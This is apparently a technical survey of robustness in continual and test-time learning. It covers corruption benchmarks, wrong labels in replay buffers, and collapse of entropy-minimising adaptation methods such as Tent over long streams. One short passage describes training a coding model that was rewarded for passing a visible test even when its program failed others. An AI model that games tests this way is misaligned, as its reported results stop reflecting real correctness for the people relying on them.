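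They next trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the distance predicted error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If resemblance explains part of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that resemble the training images less. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including bright sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The last column below is the reduction in error on the new set divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C, both compared with ordinary training.

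| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, have indistinguishable scores on ImageNet-C. On the new set, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. AugMix kept somewhat more of its gain on CIFAR-10 (70%), although its error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%.

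Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Two did worse on the new corruptions, by at most 1.1 points, and three did better, by up to 3.4 points, so the new set isn't simply harder.

How much of its gain a method keeps depends on which corruptions are in the new set. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had 57.3% and 57.2% error, barely better than the 57.4% from ordinary training, while AugMix would have had 54.3%. Because the researchers chose the corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the results may understate the gains for a camera whose faults are mostly noise and blur.

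Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions, like any other data, into one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. The four spare corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. The later LAION-C experiment also shows why the two sets should differ, since training on the test's own distortions greatly raised a model's score.

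### Do the gains carry over in sequential learners?

Wang and colleagues compared MetaMix's accuracy on what they call known and unknown corruptions of CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Known | Unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With task labels | 93.49% | 91.01% | 2.5 points |
| Without task labels | 69.78% | 63.97% | 5.8 points |

They conclude that the difference is larger without task labels, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, the error rate rises more with task labels (38%) than without them (19%).

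The bigger problem is that the researchers never define "known". The unknown scores match their averages for the 15 standard corruptions, but the known scores could come from either of two tests. The researchers may have applied the nine training operations to the test images, in which case the gap between known and unknown scores also depends on whether rotated images are easier to classify than foggy ones. Or they may have trained a second network on the 15 corruptions, which would measure familiarity more fairly. With task labels, the known score is also four points higher than MetaMix's score on clean images, so the doubts about how the program prepared its images apply here too.

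Even the "unknown" corruptions may be partly familiar, since MetaMix uses the same nine operations that Mintun and colleagues studied. Its pseudo-unseen operations are also often similar to ones in the pseudo-seen set, because horizontal and vertical shifts count as separate operations, as do horizontal and vertical shears. If the pseudo-seen set is equally likely to have five, six or seven operations, about three-quarters of training steps split at least one of these pairs between the two sets. In those steps, the LSTM learns, for example, to prepare the classifier for vertical shifts just after it has trained on horizontal ones. Holding out all the geometric operations, or all the colour ones, would be harder practice for new kinds of corruption.

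Neither LCA nor SACK adds altered images to training, so it is less of a concern that their training alterations might resemble the test corruptions. But the LCA, SACK, MetaMix and ADRM papers report corruption results only on standard types, so it is unknown how much of their gains would carry over to corruptions unlike those.

The test would be fairly easy to run because Mintun and colleagues published their code and made a CIFAR-10 version of the new corruptions, which a tester could apply to the existing Split-CIFAR10 tasks. Comparing DER++ with and without AugMix on both sets of corruptions would show whether a sequential learner keeps as much of the gain as a model trained the ordinary way, which kept 70%. Repeating the comparison after every task would show whether that share falls as training continues, for example because the network replays the same 500 images too often.

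## What happens when the learner keeps training on corrupted inputs?

A learner that keeps training while in use takes in accidental corruption as well as any deliberate changes that data augmentation makes to its training images. A contractor may label a lorry as a bus, or salt on a lens may blur a week of footage. If the learner updates itself without labels, it can also train on its own wrong predictions.

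### How a learner rehearses a wrong label

A replay buffer stores each example with its label, so it stores wrong labels too. *Parabolic Continual Learning* (2025) notes this about its own tests, in which half the training labels were wrong. If the learner stores a random sample of examples, the buffer has about the same share of wrong labels as the incoming data, but the learner uses the stored ones far more often. Suppose 50,000 images arrive once each, and the learner replays one image from a buffer of 2,000 for every new one. It then uses each slot in the buffer about 25 times on average, so a wrong label that stays there does damage many times instead of once.

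*SEED* (2026), which describes a malware detector, reports that mislabelled samples in the replay buffer significantly reduced performance. Labels for new malware tend to become more accurate over time, so the method waits one, three or eleven months before adding a sample to the buffer. During that wait, replay can't protect what the detector has learned about the newest threats. The delay helps only if someone keeps correcting the labels.

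Some replay methods make the problem worse by the way they choose what to rehearse. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) gives each stored example a score:

- δ = loss after a trial update − loss before it

A large rise in loss on a stored example usually means that the learner is about to forget it, but if the label is wrong, it can mean that the network has improved. Suppose the buffer holds a picture of a cat labelled "dog", and the network gives "dog" a probability of 60%. An update on correctly labelled cats cuts this to 30%, which raises the loss on the stored label from −ln 0.6 = 0.51 to −ln 0.3 = 1.20. MIR would give this picture priority for replay, and the network would learn to call it a dog again.

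Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, designed a method called SPHERE to reduce this effect. It averages each example's change in loss with the changes for similar stored examples, so a rise that the neighbours don't share gets less weight. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with one pass through the data and a buffer of 2,000 images, and replaced a share of the labels at random. These are the final accuracies on clean test images, without task labels:

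| Method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 19.6% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Plain replay with SPHERE | 20.9% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| GDumb | 25.2% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| PuriDivER | – | 38.6% | 37.2% | 32.2% |
| PuriDivER with SPHERE | – | 39.2% | 39.1% | 36.2% |

Plain replay lost about a quarter of its accuracy with 20% wrong labels and three-quarters with 60%. PuriDivER was far more resistant to wrong labels. It estimates how trustworthy each stored label is and sorts the examples accordingly before training on them. It also does extra training on the buffer, so comparing its accuracy with plain replay's isn't fair. But the extra training probably doesn't explain its resistance, because GDumb also trains separately on the buffer and lost about 70% of its accuracy. Without a score for PuriDivER on correct labels, we can't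 tell how much accuracy it lost in total because of the wrong ones.

SPHERE's benefit was less consistent when all the labels were correct. Adding it to another replay method, ER-ACE, lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 18.7%, although these scores varied by about three points between runs.

Wrong labels can also hurt some classes much more than others. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, plain replay averaged 33.4% but scored 5.6% on its worst class. A more elaborate replay method, X-DER, averaged 28.1% and scored 0% on its worst class.

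Randomly replaced labels are probably easier to handle than real mistakes. People confuse things that look alike, so they might label a whole group of lorries in fog as buses. The neighbours of a mislabelled lorry would be mislabelled too, and SPHERE would treat their shared rise in loss as real forgetting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors can survive the averaging. *ErrorEraser* (2025) instead models the distribution of the data to find suspicious labels, then tries to erase what the network learned from them. Groups of similar mistakes may be hard for this method to spot as well.

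Language models face a related problem when automatic tests replace labels. Sun and colleagues trained a small coding model on four successive sets of problems and rewarded any program that passed a visible test, even though it might fail others. They scored the model with full sets of tests that it had not trained on. Final accuracy was 49.1% with SPHERE and 42.8% with plain replay. But a control that scrambled the information about which problems were similar scored 48.6%, so comparing similar problems explains little of the gain.

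### Noise in the training inputs

Training inputs can be damaged even when their labels are right. Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025), in *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis*, trained networks to find faults in bearings from vibration signals, which they converted to images. The networks learned 18 sets of conditions in sequence, with different bearings, speeds and secondary faults such as misalignment. A buffer kept 10% of the earlier data. The researchers then added noise at three levels:

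| Corruption level | Share of data affected | Noise rate | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 87.67% | 0.47 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 15% | 87.51% | 0.29 points |
| High | 40% | 30% | 86.35% | 0.51 points |

Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points from mild to high corruption, but the study has no usable clean baseline, so the total effect of the noise is unknown. The reported baseline accuracy is 86.35%, the same as the high-corruption result. The two also match to the last digit on forgetting and on accuracy when each set of conditions was first learned, so one is probably a copy of the other. If the baseline is genuine, mild corruption improved accuracy by 1.3 points, which is possible because noise can work as data augmentation. If it is a copy, the true clean accuracy could be higher than all three scores. Even a genuine baseline would not be fully clean,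 because the researchers had already added 5% noise to all the data.

Risca and colleagues suggest that moderate noise may have helped the networks retain what they had learned, but the differences in forgetting are about 0.2 points and could be due to chance. The method also uses separate classifiers for separate conditions, which limits forgetting whether or not the data are noisy.

A better test would be to train two networks on the same sequence, one with added noise and one without, using the same random seeds, and then evaluate both on clean and noisy signals. If the network trained with noise did worse on clean signals, the noise would have harmed what it learned. If it did worse only on noisy signals, the cause would be harder test inputs.

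### Learning from its own answers

In test-time adaptation, the model has no labels and learns from its own predictions, known as pseudo-labels. This is like training with label noise, where the fraction of wrong labels equals the model's error rate. In ordinary label noise that fraction is fixed, but here it grows as the model gets worse.

Many methods build on one called Tent, which makes the model more certain of its answers by minimising the entropy of its predictions:

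- H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Tent changes only the scale and shift parameters in the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a similar range. Making the model more certain helps if its top guess is usually right, but the formula doesn't include the correct class.

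An example with two classes shows how an error can reinforce itself. Let z be the model's score for "no cyclist", so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the entropy is:

- dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

A training step of size η therefore changes z to z + η · z · p(1 − p). This always moves z further from zero, so the more probable class becomes even more probable. Suppose an image shows a cyclist in fog and the model assigns 70% probability to "no cyclist". With η = 1, one step raises this to 74%, and seven steps raise it above 90%. Entropy falls at each step even though the prediction is wrong.

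A real network shares its parameters across images, so this step also affects its predictions for other images. It might now miss a second cyclist whom it had narrowly recognised. In the extreme case, the network gives every image the same label with complete certainty, which brings the entropy to zero.

In their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) name two main ways that long-term adaptation fails: errors in the pseudo-labels accumulate, and the model forgets what it learned from its original training data.

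### Fifteen corruptions in a row

Early studies usually adapted a fresh copy of the model to each corruption. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced what became the standard protocol, in which a network trained on clean images meets the 15 standard corruptions in turn, all at severity 5. The network gets no signal when the corruption changes and isn't reset between corruptions. The tester scores each prediction as the input arrives, so the model can't train on the test images beforehand.

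These are the error rates on CIFAR-100-C at three points in the sequence, with the average over all 15 corruptions:

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Fog (10th) | JPEG compression (15th) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 73.0% | 50.3% | 41.2% | 46.4% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.1% | 41.5% | 41.2% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 37.2% | 71.1% | 90.4% | 60.9% |
| CoTTA | 40.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 32.5% |

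Tent had the lowest error at the start and was wrong on 90% of images by the end. From the sixth corruption onwards, it did worse than the frozen network. The method in the second row recalculates the averages and variances in the normalisation layers for each batch of images. It learns no parameters, so errors can't build up from one batch to the next.

Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed CoTTA, which takes its pseudo-labels from a network whose parameters are a running average of recent ones. This averaged network is usually more accurate than the latest version. When the original network is unsure about an image, CoTTA also averages predictions over altered copies of the image. After each update, it restores a random 1% of the parameters to their original values.

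The choice of dataset mattered too. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's average error was 20.7%, compared with 43.5% for the frozen network. Recalculating the normalisation statistics did slightly better, at 20.4%, but a tester who used only that dataset could still have concluded that Tent was safe to leave running.

### Gradual and repeated shifts

Weather usually changes more gradually than this, so Wang, Fink and colleagues ran a second test on CIFAR-10-C in which each corruption rose from severity 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next began. They averaged the results over ten random orders of the corruptions. The images were easier overall, so the frozen network's error dropped to 24.8%. Tent's error, however, rose to 30.7%, while CoTTA's was 10.4%.

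Tent, which had done much better than no adaptation, now did worse. The cause may be the length of the sequence rather than the gradual change. Each corruption took nine stages instead of one, so if every stage had as many images as before, the sequence was nine times as long and errors had more time to accumulate. A test of the same length with abrupt changes would separate the two effects.

The researchers also tested a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. They gave it 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and ran the whole sequence ten times. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Tent nearly matched the frozen model in the first round, but by the tenth its score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.8% in fog and from 40.2% to 29.8% at night. The frozen model scored 69.1% and 40.3% in every round. Because the images were the same each time, only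 the adaptation could have caused Tent's decline.

CoTTA's scores in fog and at night changed by no more than 0.2 points between the first and last rounds, so it seemed to have solved the problem.

### A stream of 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb* that CoTTA's stability didn't last. They argued that the standard ImageNet-C sequence is too short to expose slow failures, varies too much in difficulty from one corruption to the next, and contains only abrupt changes. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), addresses all three problems.

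Every image in CCC has two corruptions. As one fades out in steps of a quarter of a severity level, the other fades in. To keep the difficulty constant, the researchers first measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination, using more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose sequences of combinations that kept this accuracy close to 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Harder images are therefore unlikely to be the cause if an adapting model gets worse during a run. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the standard sequence, and each difficulty level has nine runs with different orders and speeds of change.

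These are the average accuracies with ResNet-50:

| Method | Standard sequence | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
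| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy dropping below that of the frozen network. By this definition, six of the seven existing methods that update parameters collapsed on at least two of the three CCC difficulty levels. CoTTA was nearly twice as accurate as the frozen network on the standard sequence but less than half as accurate on CCC medium.

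ETA, the best existing method on the standard sequence, scored 1.1% on CCC medium. It skips images whose predictions are too uncertain or too similar to its average prediction so far, but a confident mistake can pass the uncertainty check. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, and it avoided collapse with ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, though, it scored 38.5% on CCC medium, below the frozen model's 42.0%. On the standard sequence, EATA had scored higher than the frozen model, 44.4% to 40.1%.

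The hard level is less relevant to anyone choosing a system, because even the best method was wrong more than 90% of the time.

### Starting again

RDumb, the simplest method in the table, also performs best. It adapts in almost the same way as ETA but returns to the original parameters after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images, so errors can't build up for longer than that. Resetting does little harm because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images and then declines more slowly than it improved. The model therefore spends about a fifth of each cycle relearning.

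Press and colleagues used ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions to choose how often RDumb resets the model. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resetting limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an improvement over no adaptation. With a Swin transformer on CCC hard, RDumb scored 8.0% and the frozen model scored 9.3%.

An operator who resets the model only when something seems wrong may act too late. Press and colleagues found that the network's parameters kept growing during entropy minimisation, but grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

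*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and because one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. The drop in accuracy could be serious for a car in a snowstorm. At ten frames a second, a reset every 12,500 images would come about every 21 minutes, and the car's model would have to adapt to the snow again each time.

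*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) supports the second objection. Its method averaged 7.7% accuracy over easy, medium and hard streams with a fixed reset interval of 1,000, but 35.9% with an interval of 20,000. An interval tuned for one method may therefore greatly reduce another's accuracy. A rule that resets the model when it seems close to collapse did better, at 38.3%. That rule resets only some of the network's layers, which keeps part of what the model has learned.

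### Where methods stand in 2026

Tests have become more demanding since CCC. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares its method with a frozen model, a model that resets every 1,000 updates and several that reset adaptively, all rerun on the same data, including CCC and a stream that returns to earlier corruptions 20 times. The new method had the lowest error in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was a vision transformer on CCC hard. The paper also includes tests with deliberately damaged parameters in the original model, a useful check because staying close to that model helps only if it is reliable.

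Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, take a different approach with GAIN, which never changes the network's parameters. It keeps running averages of the network's features for each class and uses them to propose new class probabilities q for each image. It then combines these with the network's own probabilities s:

- p ∝ s^(1−λ) · q^λ

At λ = 0 the network's answer is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the proposal replaces it. Suppose the network gives "bus" 70% and "lorry" 30%, while the proposal gives them 20% and 80%. At λ = 0.5 the result is 43% for "bus" and 57% for "lorry", so the answer changes from "bus" to "lorry".

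GAIN sets λ separately for each image. It evaluates the proposal using a second estimate that allows for uncertainty in the class averages, but both estimates come from the same past images, so they can share an error. GAIN also gives an image less weight in the averages if the original network doesn't support the new answer. Without that weighting, accuracy on the standard sequence fell from 61.9% to 59.9%.

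Zhang and colleagues tested GAIN with a vision transformer on four versions of ImageNet-C. In one, the irregular stream, corruptions recur at uneven intervals and last for different lengths of time. In another, the mixed stream, images with different corruptions arrive together. Among the methods other than GAIN, REM, a 2025 method that still uses entropy minimisation, had the best or joint-best accuracy on all four versions.

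| Stream | Frozen model | REM | GAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sequence | 44.2% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| Irregular | 44.2% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Mixed, average over five severities | 62.4% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Standard sequence repeated ten times, last round | 44.2% | 61.8% | 62.5% |

GAIN and REM both did far better than no adaptation. GAIN's lead over REM was small except on the irregular stream. On the mixed stream at severity 5, REM was slightly ahead, at 59.5% to GAIN's 59.0%.

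The repeated sequence shows that collapse is still a problem for some recent methods:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| GAIN | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| REM | 60.8% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| PAID (2025) | 57.8% | 50.9% | 48.6% | 43.6% | 40.2% |
| AEA (2025) | 54.7% | 59.5% | 8.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

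AEA improved for three rounds and then failed almost completely, ending at 0.1% accuracy, which is what a network would score if it gave every image the same label out of 1,000. PAID declined steadily and fell below the frozen model in round 7. The three methods that don't change the network's parameters (GAIN, DOTA and NEO) stayed within one percentage point of their first-round accuracy. This is some evidence that freezing the parameters makes adaptation more stable, although REM was about as stable without freezing them.

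Ten rounds is still a short test. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 images per corruption and reused them in every round, so the whole run had 750,000 images, counting repeats. That is as long as the standard sequence that Press and colleagues found too short, and a tenth as long as a CCC run. GAIN's results don't include CCC, and the main comparisons leave out a model that resets on a schedule.

GAIN may also become slow to respond to new conditions, because its class averages include every image since the start. After ten rounds, each class has had about 750 images. If 75 clean ones then arrived, they would make up only about 9% of the average, assuming all images are weighted equally. A car that had spent months in snow would still compare clear streets mainly with snowy ones. GAIN might reject the resulting proposals, but none of the four streams tests this, because none returns to clean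 images.

### A minimum test

A test of a model that adapts during use needs at least a non-adapting baseline, a long input stream, several orderings of the conditions, conditions that recur, and a return to clean data.

The baseline should be a frozen copy of the model, given the same inputs. The tester should compare the two throughout the stream, because an overall average can hide a collapse. PAID averaged 47.0% over its ten rounds, above the frozen model's 44.2%, but was worse in each of the last four. It is also worth including a copy that only recalculates its normalisation statistics (if the model has suitable layers) and one that resets on a schedule. Both need little compute, and on CCC they beat most of the more complicated methods.

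The test stream should be at least as long as the operator will let the model run between resets. At ten frames a second, one round of the GAIN test would last about two hours, the standard ImageNet-C sequence 21 hours, and a CCC run nearly nine days. These conversions are rough because successive video frames resemble one another more than benchmark images do. But even a CCC run is probably weak evidence of how a car's model would perform after adapting for a year without a reset.

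Tests need several corruption orders because a single run can be misleading. The SLR method averaged 22.2% accuracy on CCC easy, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points across the nine runs. In a single run, it could easily have scored above the frozen network's 34.1% or close to zero. The runs also differed in how fast the corruptions changed, so order may not explain all of this variation.

Repeating conditions lets the tester compare performance on the same kind of input at different times. The images should be new each time, because a model may do well on repeated ones partly from having adapted to them before. The test should also include mild conditions. On the mixed stream at severity 5, AEA scored 52.4% and the frozen model 44.2%, but at severity 1 AEA scored 55.8% and the frozen model 74.8%. A test at severity 5 alone would have favoured AEA and missed its 19-point deficit at severity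 1.

Wang, Fink and colleagues warn that a model may not recover after difficult inputs, even when later ones are much closer to its original training data. When the clean images return, the tester should save a copy of the adapted model and measure the copy's accuracy on them without letting it update. Comparing this with the original model's accuracy shows how much the model has forgotten. The live model should keep adapting so that the tester can measure how long it takes to recover. Suppose the original model gets 85% of clean images right, the saved copy gets 70%, and the live model needs 5,000 images to return to 85%. At ten frames a second, the car would drive in clear weather for about eight minutes with a less accurate vision system than its original one.

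## Do corruption tests predict performance under real change over time?

Real change over time can combine covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, but corruption tests imitate only covariate shift. Corruption scores predict performance in some real conditions, such as snow, but predict it poorly in others, including fog and night.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

For *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected five datasets in which the data changed naturally over time. In their main test, a model trains on data from the years before a cut-off and makes predictions on data from the years after it. For portraits from US high-school yearbooks, the cut-off is 1970. The researchers also test each model on held-out examples from the training years.

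The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for hospital deaths. The score there is the percentage chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

| Task | Years covered | Ordinary training, tested on training years | Ordinary training, tested on later years | Best of four sequential methods, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
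| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| Topic of news headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Field of research preprints | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

With ordinary training, the drops range from 4 to 18.5 points. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their abstract, but the drops in their table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. That average doesn't represent how much a typical model's performance drops over time, because they selected datasets on which performance dropped substantially.

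The four sequential methods were plain fine-tuning in date order, two methods that protect important parameters (EWC and SI), and A-GEM, which uses stored examples to limit harmful updates. Their results were mixed, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Ordinary training was run only three times, and its scores on later years had a standard deviation of 6 points for portraits and 9 for hospital deaths.

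The preprint and satellite results are clearer. On preprints, plain fine-tuning scored 50.3% and EWC 50.4%, so protecting old knowledge added almost nothing. Yao and colleagues attribute gains like this to a bias towards the last few periods of training data. Concept shift also makes some old knowledge misleading. For example, "neural network attack" was once typical of security papers but later became more common in machine learning. On satellite images, all four methods did about ten points worse than ordinary training, more than twice the loss caused by the passage of time.

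Dates are also a poor substitute for severity levels. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, even though the later portraits were further in time from the training data. Models with ordinary training averaged 79.5% but scored 63.1% in their worst period.

### Photographs and driving footage

*The CLEAR Benchmark* divides Flickr photographs uploaded between 2004 and 2014 into successive periods, ten of which have 3,300 labelled images each. The classes are ten things whose appearance changed over that time, such as cameras and computers, plus a background class.

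Most continual-learning studies test on held-out images from the same period as the training data. CLEAR's "streaming" protocol tests on the next period, then adds those images to the training data. Accuracy fell only slightly over one step, from 77.3% on the current period to 75.6% on the next for a network with a replay buffer. The drop was larger over a longer span. A classifier trained only on the first period scored about 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth. The disadvantage of streaming is that testers can't later use the same images to measure forgetting, because the model has trained on them.

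CLEAR may understate the change because it used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find candidate images for each class before people checked them. Photographs of cameras that CLIP matched poorly with the text for that class, for example, would rarely have reached those people.

Tests with gradual change are rare. In *CLAD*, Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) surveyed papers from three major conferences in 2021 and found that only 1.5% of the 188 continual-learning experiments on classification included gradual shifts. Their own benchmark uses dashboard-camera footage from Chinese cities.

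CLAD-C presents 22,249 objects in the order the cameras recorded them, over three days and nights. Pedestrians become scarce at night and on highways, so the mix of classes changes with the light and the scenery, whereas a standard corruption test keeps that mix fixed. Verwimp and colleagues test the model at each switch between day and night, and give all six classes equal weight so that cars don't dominate. Plain fine-tuning scored 36.8%, replay from a class-balanced buffer of 1,000 objects scored 53.5%, and the best entry in a 2021 competition scored 68.6%.

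In CLAD-D, a model learns to locate objects on clear city streets, then on highways, at night and in rain. Plain fine-tuning scored 59.8 on a standard 100-point scale for object detection. The winning team reached 74.7, largely by switching to a transformer network, which cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. CLAD tests models in real darkness and rain, but it can't show how they perform over several years.

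### Effective robustness

Suppose model P scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while model Q scores 90% and 76%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this pair to argue that a robustness score should control for clean accuracy. Q does slightly better on shifted images, but it is also much better on clean ones, so it should have done better still. They define effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

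- ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. The researchers estimated β by fitting a line to 78 models that had no special robustness training. If the line gives β(80%) = 68% and β(90%) = 80%, then P's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = +7 points, and Q's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A method can have a positive ρ even if it lowers both standard and shifted accuracy, so a positive ρ doesn't show that the method is useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, which is shifted accuracy with the method minus that without it. On one test with video frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but among the ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

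Effective robustness would suit sequential learners because forgetting alone can shrink the ordinary gap between clean and shifted accuracy. A tester could estimate β, the shifted accuracy expected at a given clean accuracy, from jointly trained networks with a wide range of clean accuracies. A learner that had only forgotten would score close to β, while one that had also become more sensitive to fog would score below it.

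### From simulated to real shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including a natural shift, ImageNetV2, which is a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between models. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

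The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped on several natural shifts. But the gains on recollected datasets were only around one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Augmentation sometimes helped too. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gained 11.2 points on a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects.

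These results show that an average over corruptions isn't a general measure of robustness, but they don't show whether simulated snow predicts real snow, because ImageNetV2 doesn't test weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* For models that label every pixel of a street scene, they compared scores on simulated corruptions at severity 3 with scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

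| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | Night, rain, snow and fog | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. The brightness corruption predicted performance at night poorly, which is less surprising because it makes images lighter.

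Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. Their overall correlation of 0.76 compares raw scores, so it doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues' 0.24. Better models tend to score higher on all tests, which raises the correlation even if corruption tests measure only general quality. Recalculating the correlations after subtracting what clean scores predict would show how much the corruption tests add.

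A high correlation also does not measure the size of the drop. If every model lost 10 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but an operator relying on the simulation would expect only a third of the real loss.

### Clean accuracy as a predictor

Accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts accuracy on shifted data very closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In one test, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classified images from 2016 to 2018, and a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. The equivalent figures were 99.6% for ImageNetV2 and 99.0% for simulated fog on CIFAR-10.

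The lines are straightest after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise with two normally distributed classes. Suppose a shift multiplies the separation between the classes by α and the spread within each class by γ, and also moves the class centres in a random direction unrelated to the classifier. With many input features, a linear classifier then has approximately:

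- Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% clean accuracy gets about 82% under the shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

Where such a line holds, a clean test is enough to rank models on shifted data. To predict their accuracy, a tester still has to measure several models on shifted data, because the slope varies by shift.

The linear relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift doesn't always hold. In Miller and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise. That rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their theory predicts. On tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%.

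Later work found more exceptions. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped rather than linear relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift when models can use spurious correlations, which are features that merely tend to accompany the right answer. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative, so that models with better clean scores do worse under shift. This could happen to a sequential learner that keeps training on mislabelled data.

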